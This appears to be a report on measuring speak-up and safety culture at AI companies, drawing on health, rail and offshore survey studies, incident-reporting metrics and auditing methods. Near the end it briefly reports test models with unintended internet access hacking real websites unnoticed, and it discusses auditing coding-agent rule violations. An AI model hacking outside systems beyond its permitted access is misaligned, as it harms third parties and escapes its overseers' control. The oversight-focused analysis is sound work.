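A single open survey link protects identities, but one person can answer more than once and the organiser cannot tell who still needs a reminder. The NHS gives each employee a unique login. Every participating organisation must hire an outside survey contractor, which sends the invitations and up to six email reminders to people who have not replied. The invitation should describe a survey with unique logins as confidential rather than anonymous, because whoever runs it could connect a login to a set of answers.

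Edmondson's method revealed less about individuals because most teams returned paper forms in sealed envelopes, and she coded the answers by team instead of by person. An AI company could do something similar by having an outside firm issue one link per team, though this would make duplicate answers harder to prevent. Either way, the survey should run on the outside firm's systems, since people who build software know how easily their employer could log a visit to an internal page.

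Small groups need extra protection. The Clinical Excellence Commission considers its usual questionnaire unsuitable for teams of fewer than eight and recommends a facilitated discussion instead. It also requires at least eight respondents before a hospital reports on a profession or demographic group separately. A minimum like this fails if readers can subtract one published result from another. Suppose a report shows that a department's 12 respondents average 5.5 and that the nine in one team average 6. Readers can work out that the other three average 4. The company would have to withhold the team's result as well, or merge groups before publishing.

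A strict minimum of eight respondents per team would have hidden the results of many of Edmondson's teams, which averaged about eight respondents. An AI company's most important safety teams may be smaller still. Merging a five-person testing team with a 40-person product group would protect the testers' anonymity but make their answers almost invisible. A discussion led by an outsider is better, provided the company records that it took place and what changed as a result.

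The outside firm should keep the individual answers, and the company should receive only results for groups above the minimum size. Managers, human resources and the company's lawyers should have no access to individual records. The contract should state who can request further breakdowns and when the firm will delete the data. It also helps if the firm sends its report to the board and management at the same time, so that nobody can soften it before the board sees it.

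Written comments need their own rule, because a description of one unusual event can identify its author. A comment may also contain a warning that cannot wait for the final report. The Clinical Excellence Commission tells hospitals that use paper forms to plan how they will resolve and escalate immediate concerns. For an AI company, the outside firm could paraphrase an urgent warning and pass it on without the team name or login.

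### How often to run it

The NHS surveys its staff once a year, in the same season, and keeps the survey open for at least eight weeks. It warns that shorter periods particularly reduce responses from some groups, including people from ethnic minorities. The Clinical Excellence Commission advises against surveying during busy periods, staff rotations or other surveys. An AI company that releases models throughout the year may never have a quiet month, but it can avoid the final week before a launch and record what was happening while the survey was open.

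A year is a long gap between surveys in a company that reorganises every few months, so a reasonable compromise is to run the full scale once or twice a year and ask the three safety questions in between. More frequent surveys of small teams mostly pick up noise. In a team of eight, one person who moves from 6 to 2 lowers the average by half a point. The Scottish Government's *iMatter Health & Social Care Staff Experience Survey 2025* tests whether changes between years are larger than chance would explain, and a change has to be larger to pass when there are fewer responses.

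People also need to see the results followed up between surveys. Edmondson gave each team a report on its own results after three months. The Clinical Excellence Commission asks teams to discuss whether the results describe them accurately, what improvement would look like and how they might achieve it, and then to assign each task to a named person.

### Checking agreement before averaging

Psychological safety is by definition a shared belief, so if the members of a team hold opposite beliefs, their average describes a belief that nobody holds. One common check, for a single question, is the agreement index r_wg:

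r_wg = 1 − s²/σ²_E, where σ²_E = (A² − 1)/12

Here s² is the variance of the team's answers, which is the sum of the squared distances from the mean divided by one less than the number of people. A is the number of answer options, and σ²_E is the variance expected if people picked options at random, with each equally likely. On a seven-point scale, σ²_E is (49 − 1)/12 = 4. A result of 1 means everybody gave the same answer, and 0 means the answers are as scattered as random ones.

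If five people answer 6, 6, 5, 7 and 6, their mean is 6. The squared distances from the mean are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the variance is 2/4 = 0.5. Agreement is 1 − 0.5/4 = 0.875, so the mean is a fair description of this team.

Another team of five answers 7, 7, 7, 2 and 2, which gives a mean of 5. The squared distances from the mean add up to 30, so the variance is 30/4 = 7.5 and agreement is 1 − 7.5/4 = −0.875. The negative value means the answers are more scattered than random ones would be. Three people feel entirely safe and two feel unsafe. If all five had answered 5, the team would have the same mean and perfect agreement. Both example teams are below the eight-person minimum, so the outside firm could do this calculation but should not pass the answers to the company.

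Researchers often accept an average when agreement is 0.7 or higher, but this is only a convention. Some also replace negative values with zero, which would make a split team look the same as one with merely scattered answers. High agreement can also mean that members agree they are unsafe. A team that answers 2, 2, 1, 3 and 2 also scores 0.875.

The index can also overstate agreement. It is calculated as if random answers would cover the whole scale, but many people avoid the lower half of any workplace survey. If careless respondents used only 5, 6 and 7, the expected variance would be 0.67 instead of 4, and agreement in the first team would fall from 0.875 to 0.25. Analysts should therefore check the answers as well as the index. The formula applies to one question at a time, so the seven-item scale needs either seven calculations or a version designed for several items.

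The intraclass correlation compares the differences between teams with the differences among people in the same team, across all the teams surveyed. A value near 0 means that people's answers have almost no relation to which team they are in, and a value near 1 means that teammates answer alike while teams differ. Edmondson found 0.39 for psychological safety and only 0.03 for internal motivation (how much people care about doing their own job well). Psychological safety was therefore a property of the team to a considerable extent, unlike motivation, which belonged to the individual.

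The same statistic indicates how far to trust a team's average. With an intraclass correlation of 0.39, the standard formula gives an average of eight people's answers a reliability of about 0.84, compared with 0.66 for an average of three. A low correlation can mean that teammates disagree, but it will also be close to zero if teammates agree and every team in the company feels equally safe, because the teams then differ little from one another. The company needs r_wg to tell the two situations apart.

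When a team's scores are split, its report should show the split instead of an average, as long as the group is large enough. Someone from outside the team should then lead a conversation, without trying to find out which members gave the low scores.

### What health systems collect and publish

The NHS staff survey shows that an employer can ask about safety concerns on a large scale and publish the answers. All 206 NHS trusts, which run England's hospital, ambulance, mental health and community services, have to take part. In autumn 2025 the survey went to more than 1.5 million employees of 238 organisations, and 766,285 replied. The response rate was 49%, down from 51% a year earlier but well above the 30% minimum that the Clinical Excellence Commission recommends in New South Wales. Employees who didn't reply may still differ from those who did.

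NHS England publishes results for the whole country and for each organisation. For most questions it reports the combined share of people who agree or strongly agree, and it also combines groups of questions into scores from 0 to 10. It adjusts the figures for the mix of occupations in each trust because professions answer differently. The Nuffield Trust's *Safety culture in the NHS* reports that 81% of nurses and midwives felt secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice in 2024, compared with 73% of consultants and 72% of general managers. Differences in occupation would also distort a comparison between two AI companies if one employed mostly researchers and the other had a large sales force.

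In 2025, 71.1% of respondents said they would feel secure raising such concerns, according to the charity Patient Safety Learning. The NHS would narrowly pass the 70% benchmark that the Future of Life Institute suggests for AI companies, although it would have failed in 2024 on the broader question about raising any concern. The remaining 28.9%, more than 200,000 people, include those who neither agreed nor disagreed, so not all of them are afraid to speak up.

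Staff are less sure that speaking up leads to anything. Patient Safety Learning notes that 39% did not agree that they receive feedback about changes made in response to reported errors, near misses and incidents. In the Nuffield Trust's *Generational divides stark as NHS Staff Survey shows worrying signs* (2026), researcher Lucina Rolewicz also pointed to falling confidence that organisations act on concerns. An AI company's survey would miss this problem if it asked only whether people feel safe to speak.

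## Checking whether the survey answers can be trusted

Employees who are afraid to raise concerns may also be afraid to say so in a questionnaire, so a high score can come from a frightened workforce as well as a confident one. To tell which, an analyst has to look at who didn't answer, check the answers for signs of fear or politeness, and compare them with what people do when something goes wrong.

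### Staff who don't reply

Suppose an AI company asks its 400 staff whether they can speak up about safety. Of the 240 who reply, 180 say yes, so the company reports 75%. The share among all staff could be anywhere from 45% (180 of 400), if none of the other 160 would have said yes, to 85% (340 of 400), if all of them would have.

The lower limit on the share of all staff who agree is the response rate multiplied by the share of respondents who agreed (0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45). Adding the share who didn't reply gives the upper limit (0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85). The usual margin of error, about five and a half percentage points either way for 240 replies, doesn't cover this gap. It treats the people who replied as a random sample of the staff, which they are not if fear keeps some people from replying.

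The company in the example appears to pass the Future of Life Institute's 70% benchmark, but the share of all its staff who agree could be far lower. If 75% of respondents agree, about 93% of staff would have to respond for the company to be certain that at least 70% of all staff agree. In the 2025 NHS survey, 49% of staff replied and 71.1% of them felt secure raising clinical concerns, so the share among all staff could be anywhere from roughly 35% to 86%.

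The extremes are unlikely, and the outside firm that runs the survey can often narrow the range, starting by comparing early and late replies. Suppose 140 people answered the first invitation and 115 of them agreed (82%), while 100 answered only after reminders and 65 of them agreed (65%). If the 160 who never replied resemble the late group, about 104 of them would agree, and the share for the whole company would be 71%.

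The firm could get a better estimate by phoning 40 of the 160 people who didn't respond, chosen at random, and asking them the one question. If 20 agree, the estimate for the company falls to 65%. Even this may be too high, because some people will refuse again and a phone call feels less anonymous than a form.

Low response can also mean that people are busy or that the form is too long. *Methodological issues and pitfalls of short safety culture questionnaires* (Jagtman, Koornneef and colleagues, 2014) describes a shorter survey designed to get more replies. Fear is a more likely explanation when the missing replies cluster under one manager, or when people answer every question except the one about speaking up. The company can compare the response rate with that of a survey on a harmless topic, such as office space. If a testing team usually answers surveys like that but ignores the safety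 survey, lack of time is a poor explanation.

### Fear of identification and the wish to please

In a team of six, a respondent's job level and length of service are almost enough to identify her. Signs that staff fear being identified include blank background questions, few written comments and a lower response rate in small teams than in large ones. The outside firm can test for this fear by sending half the staff, chosen at random, a link with a personal login and the other half a link without one. If the people with logins give clearly better scores, some of them probably doubt that their answers are confidential.

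Another method protects people even if someone sees their answers. Each person tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads answer "yes", and those who get tails truthfully answer the question "In the past six months, have you kept quiet about a safety concern?" A "yes" then reveals almost nothing about the person who gave it.

If 240 people flip the coin, about 120 should get heads and automatically answer yes. If 150 people answer yes, the other 30 come from the roughly 120 who got tails, so about 25% of respondents have kept quiet. If only 10% admit this when the company asks directly, the rest are probably too afraid or embarrassed to say so. With 240 replies, the 25% estimate could be off by about 12 points in either direction, so the method is useless for a single team. It also fails if cautious people answer "no" after getting heads.

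People who aren't afraid may still give the answer they think a good employee should give. *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2012) reports that in 2010, managers at Norway's national rail administration gave much higher and more uniform scores to questions that contained the word "safety" than to related questions that did not. When the assessors asked why, a typical answer was that the word triggered a reflex to give a good score. An AI company can check for the same reflex by asking about one practice in two ways, for example "We put safety first at launch" and "We have delayed a launch because a test result was unclear."

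The rail survey also shows that a good response rate does not guarantee trustworthy answers. In 2010, 74% of staff replied, the technical set-up kept them anonymous, and they rated their organisation's reporting of incidents quite highly. But the interviews showed that while staff reported broken equipment, they kept quiet about their own and their colleagues' mistakes because they expected punishment and thought it disloyal to report a colleague. After more than 200 interviews of about 70 minutes each over two years, the assessors concluded that nobody should assess safety culture by questionnaire alone. Rolfsen worked for the consultancy that carried out the assessment, and consultancies have a commercial reason to recommend interviews, but that does not easily explain such a specific contradiction over reporting.

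Honest respondents can also misremember. *Human Factors* (2020), a paper from Australia's offshore petroleum safety regulator, NOPSEMA, points out that people who think of themselves as good employees may forget the times they saw a hazard and did not report it. Such forgetting is less likely to distort answers about a recent, specific occasion than answers about what people generally do.

Ambiguous wording causes a different error. NOPSEMA gives the example "Safety is just as important as production." People who think safety matters more and people who think it matters less should both disagree, so the same answer can mean opposite things. An AI company would have the same problem if it asked whether safety matters as much as the launch date.

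### Departed staff and different standards

A survey of current employees leaves out everyone who has resigned, including those who resigned because nobody listened to them. Suppose all 400 employees answer honestly and 300 of them (75%) feel able to speak up. Over the next year, 40 of the other 100 leave, and 30 of their 40 replacements feel able to speak up. The score rises to 82.5% (330 of 400), even though nobody who stayed has changed their mind.

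One sign of this error is a score that rises most in the teams that lost the most people. The outside firm can also use its logins to compare how people who took both surveys answered each year. In the example, their score would not have changed. The firm can send departed staff the same questions a few months after they leave, when they depend less on a manager's reference. Anyone bound by a non-disparagement agreement needs written permission to answer.

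People can also judge the same conditions by different standards. NOPSEMA describes an imaginary maintenance crew whose newcomers like its safety system, having never worked with another, but whose experienced members don't, because they have seen better ones. Similarly, an AI engineer who used to work in aviation may be unimpressed by an incident procedure that seems thorough to a colleague straight from university.

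Answers may also differ between countries. Santana and colleagues list cultural differences among the influences on psychological safety in software teams. Staff in one office may avoid the ends of a scale or consider it rude to criticise an employer. Translation can make a survey statement stronger or weaker.

The company can check whether offices apply different standards by asking everyone to rate the same fictional team, perhaps one in which an engineer waits a day before reporting a failed test. Suppose one office rates its own team 5.5 out of 7 and the fictional team 5, while another rates its own team 5 and the fictional team 3.5. The second office gives itself a lower score, but it also judges more strictly and places itself 1.5 points above the fictional team, compared with 0.5 for the first office. If the company looked only at how the offices rated their own teams, it might send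 help to the wrong office.

### One questionnaire for both cause and effect

Many studies measure both safety climate and its supposed effects by asking the same people on the same form. Kvalheim (2017), for example, tested whether work pressure predicts lower compliance with safety rules in the Norwegian oil and gas industry, and appears to have measured both with the same survey of workers. Someone who is fed up with their employer may report more pressure and more rule-breaking, so the two answers could rise and fall together even if pressure had no effect on compliance.

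This error is likely if the link between psychological safety and results weakens when someone else reports the results, as it did in Edmondson's study when outside managers rather than team members rated the learning. If no outside source exists, an AI company can split each team at random, ask one half about psychological safety and the other half about how the team handles mistakes, and compare the two sets of answers across teams. This prevents one person's bad mood from affecting both sets, though an event that upsets the whole team still can.

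### What surveys and former employees reveal about AI companies

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on an October 2026 survey by Movchan Agency. In the survey, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry, and 40% cited fear of losing company shares or the right to receive them.

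The question covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", but the headline mentioned only safety. The reported figures don't separate the three, so an engineer who said nothing when a salesperson exaggerated a product's accuracy would count the same as one who hid a dangerous test result.

The 82% is also the share of people who kept quiet at least once, not the share of concerns that went unraised, and the question as Mousicos reports it has no time limit. If everyone at a company had ten concerns over the years and an 85% chance of raising each one, about 80% of them (1 − 0.85^10) would have kept quiet at least once. A fairly open company could therefore produce nearly the same figure as Movchan's. A question about the most recent concern would be more informative.

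How far the result generalizes depends on how many people answered, how the agency found them and which jobs it counted as AI work. An open link on social media tends to attract people with a grievance, while a paid panel may include marketing staff who only use a chatbot. Movchan also published the survey on its own blog, which gives it a commercial interest in a number that attracts attention.

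Without details of the sample, the survey shows only that some people whom the agency counted as AI workers say they have held back, often because they feared for their careers or their shares. It cannot establish what proportion of staff at OpenAI, Anthropic or any other developer is afraid to raise safety concerns.

A better survey to compare it with is hard to find. *New Survey*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports its results in more detail, including the number of people who answered each item and the complete wording of the statements. But it asked experts what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do, so it can't be used to check the 82% figure.

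First-hand accounts are more detailed, though they come from few people. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covered a report commissioned by the US government that described significant safety worries among workers at leading AI companies. Perrigo returned to the subject in *The AI Tipping Point* in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Both articles show that some staff are worried, but not that they stay silent, since a worried employee may still argue with her manager every week.

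David Robinson's account is the most relevant to safety culture. He led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) says he wrote the safety reports behind 12 launches. In an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, he announced that he had left after three and a half years and argued that AI companies should be as careful as nuclear plants. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him arguing that OpenAI's habit of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

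Robinson's quoted complaints are about how the company works, particularly that it sprints from launch to launch with too little room for care. He doesn't claim in them that managers silenced him. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that he also called his former colleagues smart and hard-working people who try to make good choices. His essay is therefore weak support for the Movchan figure. A survey about speaking up could miss the problem he describes, because staff might feel free to raise any concern and still work to a schedule that leaves no time to deal with it.

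Robinson's account is more credible because he signed it and saw the launches he describes up close. But it is one person's judgement, and people who resign in protest are likely to be more critical than those who stay. Former employees who signed restrictive agreements or still own shares may keep quiet, so the number of public resignations doesn't show how many people share his view. An outside firm could check his criticism by asking current and former staff how often a launch date had cut short a safety test they were working on.

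### The survey before the Snorre A blowout

In 2004 the Norwegian oil company Statoil lost control of a well beneath Snorre A, a platform in the North Sea, and gas blew out of the seabed. Nobody was injured, but Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority called it one of the most serious incidents ever on the Norwegian shelf. In *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery*, Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008) blame a culture of optimising business performance that had spread to safety-critical work. They credit the crew's imagination with preventing a disaster.

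Staff on the platform had filled in a safety culture survey about a year before the blowout. In *Assessing safety culture*, Antonsen compared the results with two investigation reports on the blowout. NOPSEMA, which also uses the case as a warning, reports that the survey results were positive and gave no hint of a serious event. Staff described risk assessments as rigorous, said that people followed the rules and communicated well about safety, and agreed that safety had priority. The investigation then found failings in areas the survey had presented as strengths.

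The contradiction has several possible explanations. The crew may have given the official view of how the platform worked, or compared it with worse platforms. They may also have answered honestly about everyday tasks, while the blowout happened during an unusual and difficult operation on an old well. Conditions could have worsened in the year between the survey and the accident. Finally, investigators who know that a well has blown out will look for failings, and may judge ordinary shortcuts more harshly than they would have before the accident.

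Snorre A also drew researchers' attention because a blowout followed the survey, and a platform with good scores and no blowout would be unlikely to get a case study. The case shows that a good score can coexist with serious weaknesses, but estimating how often that happens would require survey results and later accident records from many sites.

An AI company can learn from Antonsen's method without waiting for a disaster. After each serious incident, someone outside the team can compare the answers from the last survey, topic by topic, with what the investigation found. If staff had praised the release tests but investigators found that people routinely skipped them, the company knows to distrust the survey's results on release testing.

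### Whether safety climate predicts accidents

Across studies that compare survey scores with injury rates, NOPSEMA reports a weak to moderate correlation of about 0.3 between better safety climate and fewer injuries. Climate scores therefore account for about 9% (0.3 squared) of the variation in injury rates. The correlation also doesn't show what causes what. A good climate may prevent injuries, a run of injuries may convince staff that their managers don't care, or something else, such as old equipment, may cause both injuries and a poor climate.

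To separate these explanations, researchers have to look at which came first. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) did so in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, a meta-analysis combining the results of many earlier studies. They found that injuries predicted safety climate better than safety climate predicted injuries. Climate also predicted injuries less well when researchers counted injuries over a longer period. Of the parts of safety climate, staff's view of management's commitment to safety predicted injuries most reliably.

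Climate still predicted injuries to some extent, so the surveys have some use. But it makes sense that staff would revise their opinion of management after a colleague gets hurt. A company therefore learns little about the future from a low score after a quarter with accidents, because the score may only reflect those accidents. Surveys are more useful as warnings when a score falls before anything has gone wrong.

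Injury rates are also a poor guide to major accidents, as the Baker report on BP warned. NOPSEMA lists the Longford gas plant, the Texas City refinery and the Macondo well as sites that had very low injury rates before their disasters. NOPSEMA finds no compelling evidence that survey scores predict safety outcomes, even for newer surveys that focus on major hazards.

Santana and colleagues describe a 2017 meta-analysis by Frazier and others that linked psychological safety to engagement, performance, creativity and job satisfaction, and most strongly to information sharing and learning. They don't list accidents among the outcomes. Information sharing matters for safety because a release manager can't act on a test result that nobody mentions, but it is still an assumption that more sharing leads to fewer accidents.

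Few AI companies could tell from their own data whether survey scores predict a team's later safety record. Suppose a company has 40 teams and finds a correlation of 0.3 between the two. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.56, so the true correlation could be strong or absent. To learn more, companies would probably have to pool several years of results, using the same survey questions and the same definition of an incident.

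### Watching what people do

A more direct check is to put people in a situation where they ought to object and see whether they do. In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (1966), Hofling, Brotzman and colleagues arranged for a doctor the nurses didn't know to phone 22 hospital wards. He told the nurse on duty to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams, the drug was not on the ward's approved list, and hospital rules did not allow such orders by phone. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give the dose. The capsules were harmless, and an observer stopped each nurse before she reached the patient.

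The researchers also described the situation to 33 other nurses and nursing students and asked what they would do. Ten of the 12 qualified nurses and all 21 students said they would not give the drug. So 94% of those asked said they would refuse, but only one of the 22 nurses who got the phone call refused. The two groups were made up of different people, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

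Rank and Jacobson (1977), in *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders*, repeated the experiment with Valium, a drug the nurses knew, and let them talk to colleagues. Only two of 18 nurses were ready to give the excessive dose. The nurses in the original experiment may have complied partly because they didn't know the drug and had nobody to consult. For an AI company, this suggests that a junior engineer is more likely to challenge a senior one if she understands the test and can show the result to someone else first.

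An AI company can run a similar check without deceiving anyone. In a rehearsal of a launch meeting, a senior colleague can play a manager who is determined to go ahead, while a junior engineer receives a log that shows a failed test. Observers record whether the engineer mentions the result, how long she takes and whether she persists after the manager dismisses it. Afterwards they ask whether she noticed the problem, since someone who misread the log had nothing to report. If the manager invites doubts in a randomly chosen half of the rehearsals, the company can also test whether this changes how engineers respond.

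The results will be imprecise with so few people. If 14 of 20 engineers challenge the manager (70%), the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. People who know it is a rehearsal may also be more willing to speak up than usual, because neither their bonus nor the launch is at stake, so the rehearsal gives stronger evidence when they stay silent than when they object. A secret test would be more realistic, but staff who discover that their employer tricked them may trust it less, and a false alarm can disrupt real work. In either case, managers should not see individual results, or staff will learn to perform for the observers.

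An assessor can also check survey answers against code reviews, in which engineers examine each other's changes. Santana and colleagues note that these reviews often leave a public and lasting record of the feedback. The assessor can take a random sample of cases in which a junior engineer reviewed a senior engineer's work, then see how often the junior asked for changes and how the senior responded. Juniors who approve everything may be afraid to object, but they may also lack the experience to spot mistakes. Objecting to a few lines of code also takes less courage than objecting to a launch, so the assessor should compare the sample with the safety concerns that staff formally raise.

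## Counting the concerns staff raise and how they are handled

When staff raise concerns through a formal channel, the company has a dated record of each report and its response. These records show how often staff report problems, how quickly investigators respond and whether anything changes. As with voluntary aviation reports, though, a rise in the count alone can't show whether more problems are occurring or staff are noticing and reporting more of them.

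### Eight measures and their pitfalls

| Measure | What to count | Out of what | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 staff | Reports received in a year, times 100 | Average number of staff that year | Case records, staff list |
| Near misses per incident | Near misses reported | Incidents in the same period | Incident log |
| Share made anonymously | Reports without a name | All reports | Case records |
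| Time to acknowledgement | Median working days from receipt to a person's first reply | All reports, answered or not | Case records |
| Time to closure | Median days from receipt to a final decision | All reports, open or closed | Case records |
| Share upheld | Reports that investigators confirmed in full or in part | Reports with a final decision | Investigation files |
| Share leading to a change | Reports that led to a changed test, rule, release or product | Reports with a final decision | Investigation files, engineering records |
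| Retaliation complaints | People who say the company punished them for reporting | People who reported in the past 12 months | Case records, personnel records |

An AI company with 500 staff and 20 reports in a year has a rate of 4 reports per 100 staff, but the rate depends heavily on which channels the company counts. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports to 4,052 organisations that use NAVEX's reporting systems. The median was 2.36 reports per 100 staff at organisations that record concerns from every source, including conversations with managers, and 1.06 at those that count only their hotline and web form. Anthropic gives its employees an emergency alert system, a general forum for safety suggestions and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its safety commitments. Counting only the anonymous channel would miss reports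 made through the other two, as well as the concern raised by the engineer in the invented case, who went straight to the release manager.

The ratio of near misses to incidents is unstable. With 30 near misses, it is 10 if there are three incidents, 30 if there is one, and undefined if there are none. The company should always show both counts beside the ratio.

A high share of anonymous reports may mean people are afraid to give their names, or that they trust the channel enough to use it at all. In a benchmark from Safecall (2026), another provider of reporting lines, 56% of cases were anonymous. NAVEX finds that people are more likely to withhold their names on the web, so the share may rise when a company replaces its phone line with a web form, even if nobody feels less safe.

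The two time measures can easily make a company look faster than it is. An automatic email shows only that the form works, so it shouldn't count as an acknowledgement. The common mistake with closure time is leaving out open cases. Suppose a company closes four of ten reports in 10 days and the other six are still open after 100. The median for closed cases is 10 days, but the median for all ten is more than 100. NAVEX's median closure time rose from 21 days in 2024 to 28 in 2025. These measures suit investigations, but a live incident needs one with a shorter timescale.

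In NAVEX's data, the median organisation upheld 44% of reports. A lower share is acceptable for safety concerns, because an engineer is right to report a suspicious log even if the cause turns out to be a broken test. Repairing that test would still count as a change resulting from the report. NAVEX's outcomes include training, discipline and dismissal, which are responses to misconduct, so an AI developer needs its own list of changes and should link each one to an engineering record.

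Retaliation complaints are the hardest of the eight to interpret. NAVEX reports that investigators upheld only 16% of them in 2025, and warns that few complaints do not necessarily mean little retaliation. Someone who was punished for one report has little reason to file another. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, suggests in *AI Companies* that companies also publish the share of people who left after reporting. That figure is more informative when compared with the departure rate of colleagues in similar jobs.

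### Why a rising count is ambiguous

NAVEX's median for all organisations rose from 1.26 reports per 100 staff in 2021 to a record 1.65 in 2025. NAVEX, which sells the systems that collect the reports, interprets the rise as a sign of stronger reporting cultures. More misconduct, or more ways to report it, could also produce the same rise.

Some evidence suggests that high counts are a good sign. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer costly lawsuits. This may be only because well-run companies both encourage reports and break fewer laws, and the study did not look at AI safety. Still, the finding is a reason to be suspicious of anyone who presents a low count as an achievement.

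### The hospital units that seemed to make more errors

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) expected better-led hospital units to make fewer drug errors, but they appeared to make more.

Edmondson studied eight units, picked at random from two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reviewing charts and visiting the units daily, and by collecting confidential written reports. She added up the errors that had harmed a patient or could have done so. The rate ranged from 2.3 per 1,000 patient-days in one unit to 23.7 in another.

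She also sent a survey about leadership and teamwork to 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 replied. A second researcher, who had not seen the error rates or the survey answers, observed and interviewed staff in each unit and ranked the eight units by how openly people discussed mistakes.

Units whose staff rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly had more detected errors, with a correlation of 0.74. Detected errors also correlated with how well staff thought their unit performed (0.76) and with the quality of relationships within it (0.74). The second researcher's ranking of the units also matched the error rates closely, except for one unit that was clearly out of order.

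Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) describes hospital units at two extremes. In the more open units, nurse managers often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes. In the punitive ones, they tended to wear business suits, and a nurse who had made an error said, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad."

Edmondson argues that a detected error rate reflects both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. Two further results support this. Harmful drug reactions that involved no human error were unrelated to leadership. If the better-led units had treated sicker patients or given more drugs, those reactions would probably have been more common there too. The correlation with coaching was also higher for errors known only from voluntary reports (0.79) than for errors that chart review also found (0.31).

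However, the study covered only eight units. Rough 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.2 to 0.96 for the first correlation and from −0.5 to 0.8 for the second, so the difference between them could be due to chance. The survey's direct measure of willingness to report had a correlation in the same direction, at 0.55, but it was not statistically significant. Edmondson acknowledges that her data cannot distinguish actual errors from detected ones. Her study gives good reason not to rank teams by their error counts, but it cannot establish that the open units were safer.

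Later research has the same difficulty. Vogus and Sutcliffe's *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways* also used reported medication errors as the outcome for nursing units. That count falls when nurses make fewer errors or when they stop reporting them.

### When reports double and problems stay level

A company can resolve some of the ambiguity by looking for problems without relying on anyone's willingness to report them. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests of its coding agent each year. In the first year, staff report 30 runs in which the agent broke a safety rule, and in the second they report 60. Auditors from outside the team also read 2,000 randomly chosen runs each year and find 40 violations both times.

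Scaling the audit results up to all 10,000 runs gives an estimate of about 200 violations a year. Staff therefore reported about 15% of them in the first year (30 of 200) and 30% in the second (60 of 200). The most likely reason reports doubled is that staff now report a larger share of violations.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. Both samples had 40 violations, but the true number of violations could have fallen by a third or risen by half. If we also allow for chance in the number of reports, reports per violation rose by a factor of between 1.1 and 3.7.

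These figures are no evidence that the agent became safer, since it broke the rules about as often as before. The company also can't tell from them why reporting increased. Staff may have become less afraid, the company may have added a "report" button to the log viewer, or one keen engineer may have filed half the reports. The comparison is fair only if the company counts two reports about the same run as one and the auditors apply the same definition with the same care in both years.

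### Estimating what goes unreported

The audit is more useful still if the auditors check whether each violation they found is already in the reporting system. Suppose 12 of the 40 from the second year are. The estimated share that goes unreported is then:

1 − 12/40 = 70%

With only 40 violations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 82%.

Biologists use a related method to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. Applied to the agent, it gives:

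total violations = (reported by staff × found by auditors) / found by both = (60 × 40) / 12 = 200

This works even if the auditors miss some violations in the runs they read, as long as they are as likely to find a violation that staff reported as one that staff didn't. In practice, both groups easily spot blatant violations, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low.

A violation may go unreported because nobody noticed it, rather than because somebody kept quiet. Suppose the access records show that staff opened only 10 of the 28 unreported logs. They therefore opened the logs for 22 of the 40 violations and reported 12 of those, or 55%. Encouraging staff to speak up wouldn't help with the 18 unopened logs, which need better monitoring. In some of the other 10 cases, someone may have opened the log without recognising the violation.

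Random samples are poor at finding rare events. In 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three serious incidents. A random sample of 1,000 of those runs would have had about a 2% chance of including any of the three. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that models with unintended internet access had hacked real websites, and that the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through its records. To find incidents like these, a company has to search all its records for a specific sign, such as a connection to an outside address.

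In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, listed questions that it said the company had not fully answered, including whether these three incidents were the only ones and whether anyone inside or outside Anthropic had warned of the risk. A company with good records can check for such warnings after every incident by searching for earlier reports of the same weakness. If it finds one, the failure lay in how the company handled the warning. If it finds none, the next step is to ask the people who worked on the system whether they had noticed anything.

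### What AI developers and others publish

AIWI finds that none of the major AI companies publishes figures on how well its reporting system works. The Future of Life Institute likewise gave all nine companies it assessed a zero on this point. Outsiders therefore can't calculate any of the eight measures for safety concerns at these companies.

Two companies have at least published policies that would make some of the measures possible. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and, in cases of retaliation, discrimination or harassment, to check on the person 30 to 45 days after closing the case. OpenAI could report how often it meets these deadlines, but AIWI found no performance indicators in the policy and no commitment to report regularly on how much staff use the system.

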